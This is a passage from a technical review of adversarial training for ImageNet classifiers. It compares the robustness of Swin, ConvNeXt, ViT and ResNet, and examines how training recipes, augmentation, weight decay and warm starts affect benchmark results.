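Swin and ConvNeXt alternate in the first six rows, with Swin slightly ahead at each size, and all the other models are well below them. ResNet-152 has about a fifth more parameters than Swin-S but is 8.9 points less robust. ViT-S trails Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S by 11 or 12 points, partly because it has less than half as many parameters as either. At size B, the three families have nearly equal parameter counts, but ViT still trails Swin by 7.6 points and ConvNeXt by 7.1.

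The scores Liu and colleagues report don't support the general statement in their introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network, beats ViT-B by 4.6 points with less than 60% of its parameters, and even ResNet-152 is ahead of ViT-S. Their later conclusion that convolutional networks can be competitive with transformers, "albeit slightly worse", fits the scores better.

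All four networks listed on RobustBench score 1.0 to 2.7 points lower there, and Swin's lead narrows at both sizes. The next table gives Swin's lead over ConvNeXt in points for each test, negative where ConvNeXt is ahead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full radius, and PGD-100 takes 100 small steps.

| Test | Size S | Size B | Size L |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1,000 images | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
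| PGD-100, 1,000 images | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| AutoAttack, 1,000 images | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| AutoAttack, 5,000 images | | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Clean accuracy, 50,000 images | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Swin leads under every attack and at every size, which is stronger evidence than a single pair of scores. But the eleven differences are not independent, because they all come from the same six networks, mostly tested on the same 1,000 images. Only the three sizes provide separately trained pairs. If the two families were equally robust and chance decided each pair, all three pairs would favour the same family one time in four.

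At sizes S and B, ConvNeXt is slightly more accurate than Swin on the unmodified images of the full validation set, while Swin is slightly more accurate under attack. A user who cares about both has little reason to prefer either network at those sizes. At size L, Swin is more accurate on both.

### Other radii and transferred attacks

A ranking at radius 4/255 might not hold at 2/255 or 8/255. Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains an earlier disagreement, in which one study found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another found no difference, at different radii. They therefore compute a curve for each network instead of a single score. For every image $i$, they search for the smallest radius $\epsilon_i$ at which the attack succeeds. They can do this by repeatedly halving an interval, because every change permitted at a small radius is also permitted at a larger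 one. The curve is the share of images that survive at each radius,

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\, i : \epsilon_i > \epsilon \,\}\big| ,$$

so that $R(0)$ is the clean accuracy and $R(4/255)$ is the robust accuracy in the tables above.

The curves for networks trained at 4/255 fall in much the same way, and those within a family are nearly parallel. Swin-L remains the best transformer and ConvNeXt-L the best convolutional network, so their lead is not specific to an attack radius of 4/255. The exception is a ResNet-152 that another group trained at a larger radius. It scores 41.0% at 4/255, below the ARES-Bench ResNet-152's 46.7%, but scores higher than that network at 8/255, so the training radius can reverse a ranking even within one architecture.

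Adversarial training also reverses the robustness ranking of ViT and Swin. Among normally trained networks, ViT resists large perturbations best and Swin-B is one of those whose accuracy falls fastest, but all of them are far less robust than adversarially trained networks. Results from attacks on normally trained ViT and Swin classifiers are therefore little help in choosing between the two for adversarial training.

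The benchmark also includes transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights and instead computes adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, to use against the target. Liu and colleagues used five such methods at a radius of 8/255. Their main one, VMI-FGSM, takes 20 steps and stabilises each gradient using 10 samples from near the current image.

Transfer attacks can check AutoAttack's results. If a network resisted direct attacks only because its gradients were uninformative, adversarial examples made on a surrogate with good gradients could fool it unexpectedly often. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. Networks with higher robust accuracy under direct attack generally also resisted transferred examples better. ConvNeXt was the best of the convolutional networks, and Swin was the best of the transformers.

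This agreement makes the large differences between families more credible, but it adds little to the comparison between Swin and ConvNeXt. Networks tend to resist adversarial examples better when the surrogate used to generate them has a different architecture. A network's average score under transfer attacks therefore depends on how many of the surrogates resemble it, and a difference of a point or two could come from the choice of surrogates.

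### The gap to ResNets under equal training

The comparison with ResNets is the weakest part of the experiment because the Swin and ConvNeXt networks trained for more than three times as many passes per image, with a different optimizer. Two results in ARES-Bench suggest that its ResNets could have been more robust. On the same 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues took from RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 36.9%, against 34.1% for their own, and a WideResNet-50-2 from the same source reaches 41.7%, against 39.3%. Their ResNet-50 is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images, so some of its gap is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but their WideResNet-50-2 is only 0.3 points more accurate.

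Studies that trained convolutional networks and transformers for the same number of epochs found much smaller gaps. Singh and colleagues list these networks' scores on the RobustBench images. In *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S for 100 epochs with a single attack step, and the networks scored 35.5% and 36.6%. Another group trained a ResNet-101, a ViT-B and a Swin-B for 90 epochs with three attack steps, and these scored 41.0%, 43.0% and 48.1%.

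| Lead in robust accuracy | Equal epochs (points) | ARES-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S over ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| ViT-B over ResNet-101 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Swin-B over ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 15.1 |

The studies differ in more than the number of epochs, so the difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of longer training. Most of that difference comes from Swin-B, whose robust accuracy rises from 48.1% to 56.2% on the same 5,000 images. The ResNet-101 scores almost the same in both studies, 41.0% after 90 epochs and 42.2% after 95. The ARES-Bench recipe made Swin much more robust than earlier training had, but the ResNets never received an equivalent recipe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a ResNet-101 would have gained eight points from one, gained two, or failed to train.

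Some advantage over ResNet probably remains. After the same number of training epochs, Swin-B is still 7 points ahead of ResNet-101, although it also has about twice as many parameters. The 15-point gap in ARES-Bench probably reflects a combination of a newer architecture, a larger network and a better recipe.

The XCiT scores in the benchmark, which range from 43.1% to 49.6%, have the same weakness to a greater degree. Liu and colleagues took these transformers from another group, which had trained them for 110 epochs with one attack step, or 220 passes per image, compared with 1,200 for Swin.

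### Whether the shared recipe suits every network equally

The ViT results show that identical training is not always a fair test. With the shared recipe, the ARES-Bench ViT-B reached 49.7% after 1,200 passes per image. Singh and colleagues reached 50.0% with the same architecture after only 150 passes of adversarial training, starting from a network already trained on clean images. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2023), reached 53.5% with 900 passes. The ARES-Bench Swin-B leads the ARES-Bench ViT-B by 7.6 points, but it leads Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal's network by only 2.7.

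The ARES-Bench result is therefore evidence about ViT under a recipe that suits it badly. A shared recipe is arguably the only way to change nothing but the architecture. But for someone choosing a network, it is more useful to compare architectures when each has the best training available for it, and a shared recipe can stand in for that comparison only if it suits all of them about equally well.

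It is more plausible that a shared training recipe allows a fair comparison for Swin and ConvNeXt than for any other pair in the study. At size B they have 87.7 and 88.6 million parameters and need 15.5 and 15.4 GFLOPs, and at size L their parameter counts differ by less than 1%. They also share most of their design. But the recipe's basic settings come from Swin's ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues refined them on Swin-S. They trained eight versions of Swin-S with different combinations of augmentation, label smoothing, weight decay and weight averaging, then used the settings of the most robust one for ConvNeXt without a similar search.

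This could favour Swin in two ways. First, the settings may fit it better. Second, the Swin-S in the comparison is the best of the eight versions, with the same 55.6% in the comparison as in the test of those versions, so part of its score may be luck on the test images. ConvNeXt-S had only one attempt. The next two Swin-S versions scored 55.4% and 54.9%, so the advantage from selection is probably a few tenths of a point, out of a gap of 1.3 points.

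Singh and colleagues developed their recipe on ConvNeXt and ViT, so their results partly show how ConvNeXt would do with a search of its own. Their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained for 250 epochs with three attack steps, has a robust accuracy of 56.28%, compared with 56.16% for the ARES-Bench Swin-B after 300 epochs. Swin's lead at size B therefore disappears with a recipe developed partly on ConvNeXt. The stem is unlikely to be the reason, since it added only 0.04 points in their shorter runs at this size. However, the starting point also differs, because Singh and colleagues began from a network trained on clean images.

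It is also unclear which weights the two largest ARES-Bench networks, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, started from. Some of the experiments began from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, but Liu and colleagues do not state whether either of these two did. They conclude that ImageNet-21K weights made larger robust networks practical to train, which suggests that at least one of the two started from them. However, they write in their appendix that the 300-epoch schedule is for networks "without pre-trained models", and Reznik and colleagues give 300 epochs for both. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes both as adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-category version, but this would be true whatever weights they started from.

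If only one of the two size-L networks started from ImageNet-21K weights, the comparison between them would be unequal, though the effect on robust accuracy is probably small. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-B both ways and measured robust accuracy of 57.3% from random weights and 57.4% from ImageNet-21K weights. Clean accuracy rose more, by 0.9 points, from 76.6% to 77.5%. Clean scores on the full validation set show a gap of the same size. ConvNeXt gains 1.0 point from S to B and another 1.0 from B to L, while Swin gains 1.0 and then 1.9. An ImageNet-21K start for Swin-L alone could explain Swin's extra 0.9 points, but Swin may also just benefit more from size, and the Swin-B comparison used only 1,000 images. The training logs would show which weights each network started from, which can't be determined from the published scores.

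Liu and colleagues trained each network once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Swin leads at all three sizes, but factors other than attention could account for much of its lead: selection at S, tuning at B, and possibly the starting weights at L. Even if the architecture accounts for the whole lead, that lead is smaller than the 2.7 points gained on the larger test set by moving from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L.

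## Experiments on the training recipe

In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues trained Swin and ConvNeXt on blended, recoloured and partly erased images. Five months earlier, the researchers who then held the ImageNet record had recommended against most of these distortions. The two groups also disagree about weight decay, and both disagree with Singh and colleagues about how to start training. Any of these settings could make a shared recipe favour one architecture over the other.

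### The case for light augmentation

The recommendation comes from Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. They began with the standard settings for ordinary transformer training, which are a weight decay of 0.05 and four heavy augmentations. These are RandAugment, Mixup, random erasing and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. With these settings, adversarial training of XCiT-S12, a 26-million-parameter version of XCiT, gave a robust accuracy of only 28.70%. The ResNet-50 of Bai and colleagues reached 35.51%, although XCiT-S12 is 6 points ahead of a ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

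To find better settings, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most were XCiT-N12 networks, which have just 3 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy with APGD on the cross-entropy loss instead of the full AutoAttack. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four augmentations. Robust and clean accuracy were both higher with no augmentation (39.22% and 66.78%) than with all four (35.38% and 56.64%).

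The final recipe keeps only random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter as data augmentation. It raises the weight decay tenfold to 0.5 and increases the attack radius gradually over the first ten epochs. These changes were added to XCiT-S12 one at a time on the full ImageNet.

| Change, each added to those above it | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer settings | 71.68 | 28.70 |
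| Gradual increase of the radius | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| Light augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

The effect on ConvNeXt-T was larger. With the usual settings, its clean and robust accuracy were both 0.08%, no better than giving the same answer for every image, which would be right about 0.1% of the time. With the light recipe, it reached 71.64% clean accuracy and 44.44% robust accuracy, more than XCiT-S12.

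Debenedetti and colleagues explain the result in terms of network capacity. Adversarial training already needs more capacity than ordinary training, as Mądry and colleagues had found, and it also acts as a regularizer. Heavily distorting the images as well uses up more capacity and helps less than it would in ordinary training.

ConvNeXt's jump from 0.08% to 44.44% cannot be attributed to augmentation alone, because the failed and successful runs also differ in weight decay. ConvNeXt-T also failed with heavy augmentation when the radius increased gradually, so the radius schedule was not the sole cause, but no run separated the effects of augmentation and weight decay. The search used a very small network, which has the least spare capacity, and its results did not always carry over to the full dataset. For example, increasing the radius gradually gained up to 4.4 points on 100 classes but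 0.7 on all 1,000.

The failures also depended on details of the schedule. Bai and colleagues had reported that training DeiT-S, which has the same architecture as ViT-S, collapsed under heavy augmentation unless the augmentation's intensity rose slowly. Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce the collapse. Their DeiT-S reached 32.70% with full augmentation from the start, and they suspect it trained successfully because their learning rate rose over ten epochs instead of five. If a slower rise in the learning rate is enough to prevent the collapse, the problem may lie in the first epochs of training rather than in heavy augmentation itself.

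### Starting from a network trained on clean images

Singh and colleagues dealt with those first epochs by starting from a network already trained to classify clean images. They used publicly available weights from ordinary training on the same 1.28 million images, so the warm start adds no data. Their experiment changes the training step by step for three networks, including the isotropic ConvNeXt, which has ViT's fixed grid.

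| Training, each change added to those above it | ConvNeXt-T (%) | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S (%) | ViT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Warm start | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images, after training with 2-step APGD. Together, the changes to the training recipe raise ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by 11.5 points and its clean accuracy from 64.0% to 72.4%. The network's architecture is the same in every row.

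The warm start alone adds 4.5 points to ConvNeXt-T and makes the heavy augmentation in the next row possible. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. A random network has to learn what objects look like from images that are blended, cut up and attacked at the same time. Early on, an attack can change almost any prediction it makes, and predicting the same class for every image is a simple way to limit the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks do this. A network trained on clean images starts with a low clean loss and features that already separate the classes, so adversarial training only has to make those features harder to disturb. Most of the starting networks had also been trained with the same heavy augmentation during their ordinary training.

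This explanation is plausible, but heavy augmentation can also work without a warm start. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S and Swin-B from random weights with heavy augmentation, and both became highly robust. They trained for 300 epochs, left out CutMix, and used a peak learning rate half that of Singh and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a robust ViT-B from random weights for 300 epochs, using heavy augmentation that included CutMix. Singh and colleagues attribute its success to the larger network and to the longer schedule, in which the learning rate can rise less steeply. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that large models still benefit from strong augmentation, but they did not train a ViT-B with light augmentation for comparison, so their result does not show that heavy augmentation helped.

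Much of the warm start's benefit may come from shortening the training needed. Singh and colleagues measured it only at 50 epochs, which gives a randomly initialized network little time to learn. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T from random weights for 110 epochs with one attack step. It reached 44.4%, compared with 41.6% for the warm-started network that saw only random crops. The Swin-B of Liu and colleagues became about equally robust from random weights and from ImageNet-21K weights, but the ImageNet-21K version needed only about 100 of the 300 epochs. On this evidence, a warm start makes training faster and more stable, but probably does not raise the accuracy that a long run eventually reaches.

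Better clean weights are not a better starting point either. Singh and colleagues replaced their usual initial weights with ones pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With the new weights, the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T was 0.2 points higher after 50 epochs of adversarial training and 0.3 points lower after 300. That of ViT-B was 0.4 points lower, a difference of about 20 images out of 5,000.

Starting adversarial training from some pretrained weights lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues pretrained a Swin-B with SimMIM, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and its robust accuracy was 55.9% instead of 57.3%. When they started a ViT-B from the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, robust accuracy fell from 49.7% to 42.8% and clean accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. They suggest that the image half, once separated from the text half, has to be largely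 rebuilt during adversarial training. Each result comes from a single run with settings chosen for other networks, so a recipe designed for CLIP weights might lose less accuracy.

### Which augmentations help

In Singh and colleagues' ablation, heavy augmentation adds 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T but only 0.1 to ViT-S. The ConvNeXt-T gain overstates the case against the light recipe, because the baseline uses only random crops, while the light recipe also includes flips and colour jitter. A further experiment tests all three levels of augmentation on networks with a convolutional stem, a warm start and 50 epochs of training.

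| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ViT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Crops, flips and colour jitter | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 44.0 |

More than half of ConvNeXt-T's 5.3-point gain comes from flips and colour jitter, which are uncontroversial. With a warm start, the heavy augmentations that Debenedetti and colleagues advised against add another 2.2 points to ConvNeXt-T but only 0.4 to ViT-S.

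The table also shows that the ranking of two architectures can reverse when their shared recipe changes. With random crops, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points, but with heavy augmentation it trails by 3.5. Each comparison trains both networks the same way, so either could have appeared in a paper as a fair test of attention against convolution. With the original patch stems, ConvNeXt-T leads at every stage of the recipe, by between 2.5 and 7.3 points.

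Convolution does not seem to explain why ConvNeXt-T gains more from heavy augmentation. The isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention, yet it loses 0.4 points when heavy augmentation is added and gains 5.7 from longer training, much like ViT-S. Singh and colleagues conclude that isotropic networks need more epochs before heavy augmentation helps. They may be right, but they did not train an isotropic network for 300 epochs with light augmentation, so the benefit of extra epochs cannot be separated from the delayed benefit of augmentation.

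The best evidence on Swin is an ablation by Liu and colleagues on Swin-S. They added one technique at a time and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| Change, each added to those above it | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the techniques | 73.9 | 48.7 | |
| RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Mixup | 76.4 | 54.9 | 5.2 |
| Label smoothing | 76.9 | 55.4 | 0.5 |
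| Weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 | 0.2 |

Mixup adds 5.2 points (52 test images), three quarters of the total gain. Its gain is similar, at 4.8 points, when measured with 100-step PGD. The other gains are too small to rule out chance on this test: 10 images for RandAugment, 5 for label smoothing and 2 for weight averaging.

The order of the changes matters too. Label smoothing may add little after Mixup, which already replaces hard labels with blended ones. Singh and colleagues likewise found that label smoothing had almost no effect on a ConvNeXt-T trained with Mixup and CutMix (47.4% without it, 47.5% with it). They also saw little or no benefit from weight averaging.

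Mixup had the opposite effect in the search by Debenedetti and colleagues, where adding it alone lowered XCiT-N12's result by 0.7 points. XCiT-N12 has only 3 million parameters, compared with about 50 million for Swin-S. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of such techniques to reduced overfitting. A large network trained for 300 epochs can fit the training images and the particular attacks on them too closely, and Mixup keeps supplying new blends. A network too small to fit its training set does not have this problem, so the blends only make its task harder. This would explain both results, and it suggests that an augmentation policy chosen on a tiny network is a poor guide for Swin-B or ConvNeXt-L.

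### Longer training and stronger attacks

Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs improved ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points. Singh and colleagues compared 50 with 250 epochs for size-B networks with a convolutional stem. ConvNeXt-B rose from 54.38% to 56.14% and ViT-B from 52.58% to 54.66%, so longer training also helps larger networks, by a similar amount for both designs.

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) had reached the opposite conclusion in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. They found that training ViT-B or Swin-B for 80 epochs was no better than training for 40, and sometimes worse. Their tests used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Both datasets are far smaller than ImageNet, so a model learns less that is new from each additional epoch and is more likely to overfit.

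Mo and colleagues' advice to use SGD may also be specific to small datasets. For Swin-B on CIFAR-10, they measured 46.89% with SGD and at best 45.20% with AdamW. But Liu and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Rebuffi and colleagues all used AdamW for their strongest ImageNet networks. These results show that SGD is unnecessary on ImageNet, but not that AdamW is better, because none of the three groups reports a comparison with SGD on the same transformer or ConvNeXt.

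Mo and colleagues found that gradient clipping mattered much more for ViT's training stability than for Swin's on CIFAR-10. Clipping scales down any weight gradient whose length exceeds a limit, here 1. Without it, ViT-B stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing among ten classes, and with it ViT-B reached 48.33%. Swin-B reached 44.90% without clipping and 45.28% with it. A comparison without clipping would therefore have made Swin look far more robust than ViT, when ViT had simply failed to train.

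The attack used in training matters as well. Singh and colleagues varied its type and its number of steps.

| Network and schedule | Change in the training attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | 2-step PGD to 2-step APGD | 45.4 to 46.5 | 72.8 to 71.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem, 50 epochs | 1 to 2 steps of APGD | 46.4 to 47.5 | 71.0 to 69.1 |
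| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem, 300 epochs | 2 to 3 steps of APGD | 49.46 to 50.16 | 72.72 to 72.70 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, 250 epochs | 2 to 3 steps of APGD | 56.14 to 56.28 | 75.90 to 75.18 |

Robust accuracy rises in every row, but in three of the four the network loses more clean accuracy than it gains in robust accuracy. A stronger training attack therefore partly trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The exception is the third step for ConvNeXt-T, which adds 0.7 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. For ConvNeXt-B, the third step makes the network robust on 7 more images out of 5,000. Singh and colleagues regard two steps as a good compromise.

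Training with a single step is riskier than the second row suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained XCiT-L12, their largest network, with one step and measured 43.78%, less than the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which is half its size. With two steps, XCiT-L12 reached 47.60%. The one-step XCiT-L12 was slightly better than XCiT-M12 under ordinary PGD with ten steps (52.22% against 51.50%) but worse under APGD (46.14% against 47.58%). Apparently it had partly learned to resist weak attacks instead of becoming more robust in general.

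The extreme form of this failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to make the single-step attack ineffective, but any attack with several steps defeats it completely. Rebuffi and colleagues saw this in a ViT-B trained on clean and attacked images together, with a few separate parameters for each kind. Training with either of two single-step methods gave a robust accuracy of 0.00% under 40-step PGD. Training with two-step PGD gave 49.87%, and using five steps added only 0.4 points, for 50.27%.

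### Why the studies disagree about weight decay

Weight decay discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely. Three groups tested it and seem to reach three different conclusions.

| Network | Augmentation | Robust accuracy at each weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues | light | 38.78% at 0.05, 41.78% at 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | heavy | 47.2% at 0.005, 47.5% at 0.05, 27.5% at 0.5 |
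| ViT-S with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | heavy | 44.0% at 0.005, 44.0% at 0.05, 37.2% at 0.5 |
| Swin-S, Liu and colleagues | heavy | 55.4% at 0, 54.7% at 0.01, 54.4% at 0.05, 53.7% at 0.1 |

A weight decay of 0.5 led to a gain of 3 points in one study and a loss of 20 in another. Differences in augmentation probably explain part of this gap. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay helped because they had removed the heavy augmentation, so the network could benefit from another regularizer. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that with enough augmentation, further regularization only limits what the network can learn.

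The remaining difference, between Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, may come from the length of training. At each update, AdamW multiplies every weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Leaving aside what the gradients add, the fraction of the starting weights that survives a whole run is

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \;\approx\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big).$$

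The effect therefore depends on the sum of the learning rates as well as on $\lambda$. The 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues have about 46,000 updates at an average learning rate near 0.0005, for a sum of about 23. The 300-epoch runs of Liu and colleagues have about 750,000 updates at an average near 0.00025, for a sum of about 188.

| Runs | Weight decay | Exponent | Fraction of starting weights left |
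|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.00001 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | 9.4 | 0.00008 |

Measured by the exponent, the same setting of 0.05 is thus about eight times as strong in the longer runs, which makes it closer to the 0.5 of Singh and colleagues than to their 0.05. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found harm at a value that Singh and colleagues found harmless. The loss of 1.0 point could also be partly chance, since it was measured on 1,000 images.

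The calculation also suggests why a weight decay of 0.5 was so damaging for the warm-started networks. It removes nearly everything they learned in ordinary training, and 50 epochs leave little time to relearn it. The Swin-S of Liu and colleagues started from random weights, so it had no earlier training to lose. No experiment in either study tests this explanation, and gradient updates rebuild weights while decay shrinks them, so the fractions indicate only how strongly decay pulls the weights toward zero. But they are reason enough not to copy a weight decay from one schedule to another.

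### The range of scores within one architecture

Comparing versions of the same network trained by different groups shows the effect of the whole recipe. The 90-epoch Swin-B and ViT-B in the table below come from the developers of EasyRobust, a software library for robust training. All the scores below are for the RobustBench images, though for the ViT-B of Rebuffi and colleagues this is only very probable.

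| Network | Trained by | Start | Epochs, attack steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | warm | | 38.30 |
| Swin-B | EasyRobust | | 90, 3 | 48.10 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | random | 300, 3 | 56.16 |
| ViT-B | Mo and colleagues | warm | | 34.40 |
| ViT-B | EasyRobust | | 90, 3 | 43.02 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | warm | 50, 2 | 50.02 |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi and colleagues | random | 300, 2 | 53.50 |

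The range is 17.9 points for Swin-B and 19.1 for ViT-B. Differences in testing explain very little of it. Mo and colleagues report 38.61% for their Swin-B, 0.3 points above its leaderboard figure. Rebuffi and colleagues report 54.15% for their ViT-B, 0.65 points above the figure in the table, but they tested on the full validation set and added another attack to AutoAttack.

Two papers report different figures for the EasyRobust Swin-B. Singh and colleagues list 90 epochs and a robust accuracy of 48.10%, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues, who had discussed the training settings with its developers, give 300 epochs and 47.42%. The clean accuracies also differ (74.76% and 75.05%), so these may be two versions of the network. This uncertainty affects any conclusion about the number of epochs, but both robust accuracies lie far from either end of the range.

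Augmentation could explain most of the increase from 48.10% to 56.16%. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the EasyRobust Swin-B was trained with light augmentation, and in the Swin-S ablation, RandAugment and Mixup together added 6.2 points. The low score of Mo and colleagues is harder to explain, because their recipe includes a warm start, Mixup and CutMix. These are evidently not enough by themselves. Mo and colleagues also used SGD and short training, which they had chosen on small datasets, but no experiment isolates the cause of the low ImageNet score.

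The range within Swin-B is more than fifty times the 0.34-point gap between the ARES-Bench Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and over sixteen times the 1.08-point gap at size L. This comparison exaggerates the practical uncertainty, since nobody choosing a network today would train it with the weakest recipe of 2022. The effect of changing a single setting within a good recipe is a fairer comparison. Training with APGD instead of PGD changed ConvNeXt-T's result by 1.1 points, a second attack step changed it by another 1.1, and a weight decay of 0.05 instead of zero changed Swin-S's result by 1.0.

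Each of these ordinary choices changes the result by about as much as Swin's lead at size L and about three times its lead at size B. If one of them suited Swin slightly better than ConvNeXt, it could produce the whole lead. Ruling this out would require testing the same series of recipe changes on both networks, but the published ablations cover Swin-S in one study and ConvNeXt-T in another, with different attacks, schedules and test images.

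## Comparisons that isolate design features

Changing the training recipe can change a network's robust accuracy by more than the gap between Swin and ConvNeXt. Measuring a design feature's effect therefore requires networks that share a recipe and differ only in that feature. Three of the networks that Singh and colleagues trained come close. ViT-S uses attention on a fixed 14 by 14 grid, and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses depthwise convolution on the same grid, so the two differ mainly in how they combine information across positions. ConvNeXt-T also uses depthwise convolution, but its grid shrinks in stages.

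### Attention, convolution and the shrinking grid

After training with the full recipe, ViT-S has a robust accuracy of 44.0%, the isotropic ConvNeXt-S 44.2% and ConvNeXt-T 48.6%. Replacing attention with convolution changes robust accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 10 images out of 5,000, while the hierarchical design adds more than 4 points. The table shows both effects at each stage of the recipe.

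| Training, each change added to those above it | Convolution instead of attention, isotropic (points) | Hierarchical instead of isotropic, convolution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | −0.1 | +5.4 |
| Warm start | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| Heavy augmentation | −0.7 | +8.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | +0.2 | +4.4 |

The advantage of hierarchical networks over isotropic ones varies a lot because, within 50 epochs, heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T but had no effect on the isotropic networks. Still, the advantage is positive in every row, and the final advantage of 4.4 points is more than four standard errors. Attention and convolution tied, but the standard error of an unpaired difference is about one point, so a true gap of up to two points in either direction is still possible.

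Some of ConvNeXt-T's advantage over the isotropic ConvNeXt-S could come from size, since ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and the isotropic network has 22.3 million. A comparison of two base-size networks with similar parameter counts suggests that size explains less than half of the advantage. After 50 epochs with a warm start and heavy augmentation, ConvNeXt-B (88.6 million parameters) reached 54.3% and ViT-B (86.6 million) reached 50.0%. These two networks differ in their mixing operation as well as their grid, but the mixing operation made little difference in the small networks.

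About half of ConvNeXt-T's 4.4-point gain in robust accuracy over the isotropic ConvNeXt-S comes from classifying more unmodified images correctly, 72.4% against 69.0%. The rest comes from resistance to attack. Of the images that each network classifies correctly when they are clean, ConvNeXt-T still classifies 67% correctly under attack and the isotropic network 64%. If ConvNeXt-T's share were also 64%, its robust accuracy would be 46.4%, and the gain would be about half as large.

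"Hierarchical" also covers several differences. ConvNeXt-T starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 in ViT-S, so it computes its early features on a much finer grid. It then shrinks the grid in stages, doubling its channels each time. An isotropic network with 4 by 4 patches would separate the effect of patch size from the effect of shrinking the grid, but it would have to process 3,136 positions in every block, 16 times as many as ViT-S.

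A complete two-by-two comparison would need a fourth network, a hierarchical one built on attention. Swin is the obvious choice, but Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to train it. Liu and colleagues trained Swin in ARES-Bench, but their study lacks another of the four networks, the isotropic ConvNeXt.

| Study and size | Grid | Attention | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, small | isotropic | ViT-S, 44.0% | isotropic ConvNeXt-S, 44.2% |
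| Singh and colleagues, small | hierarchical | not trained | ConvNeXt-T, 48.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, base | isotropic | ViT-B, 49.7% | not trained |
| Liu and colleagues, base | hierarchical | Swin-B, 57.3% | ConvNeXt-B, 56.8% |

The studies differ in network size, training recipe and test images, so a Swin score from ARES-Bench can't stand in for the missing Swin score among the small networks. The differences within each study can still be compared, and they agree. Attention and convolution score within half a point of each other in both hierarchical and non-hierarchical networks. Hierarchical networks are clearly ahead with either operation, although part of Swin-B's lead over ViT-B comes from a training recipe that suited ViT poorly.

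### Cutting up the image more gently

Singh and colleagues also trained each of their networks with a convolutional stem. For ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S, this stem has four 3x3 convolutions, each of which halves the grid, giving 112, 56, 28 and finally 14 positions per side. Layer normalization and a GELU follow each convolution. ConvNeXt-T needs only two such convolutions, because its first grid has 56 positions per side.

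| Network | Epochs | Patch stem (%) | Convolutional stem (%) | Gain (points) |
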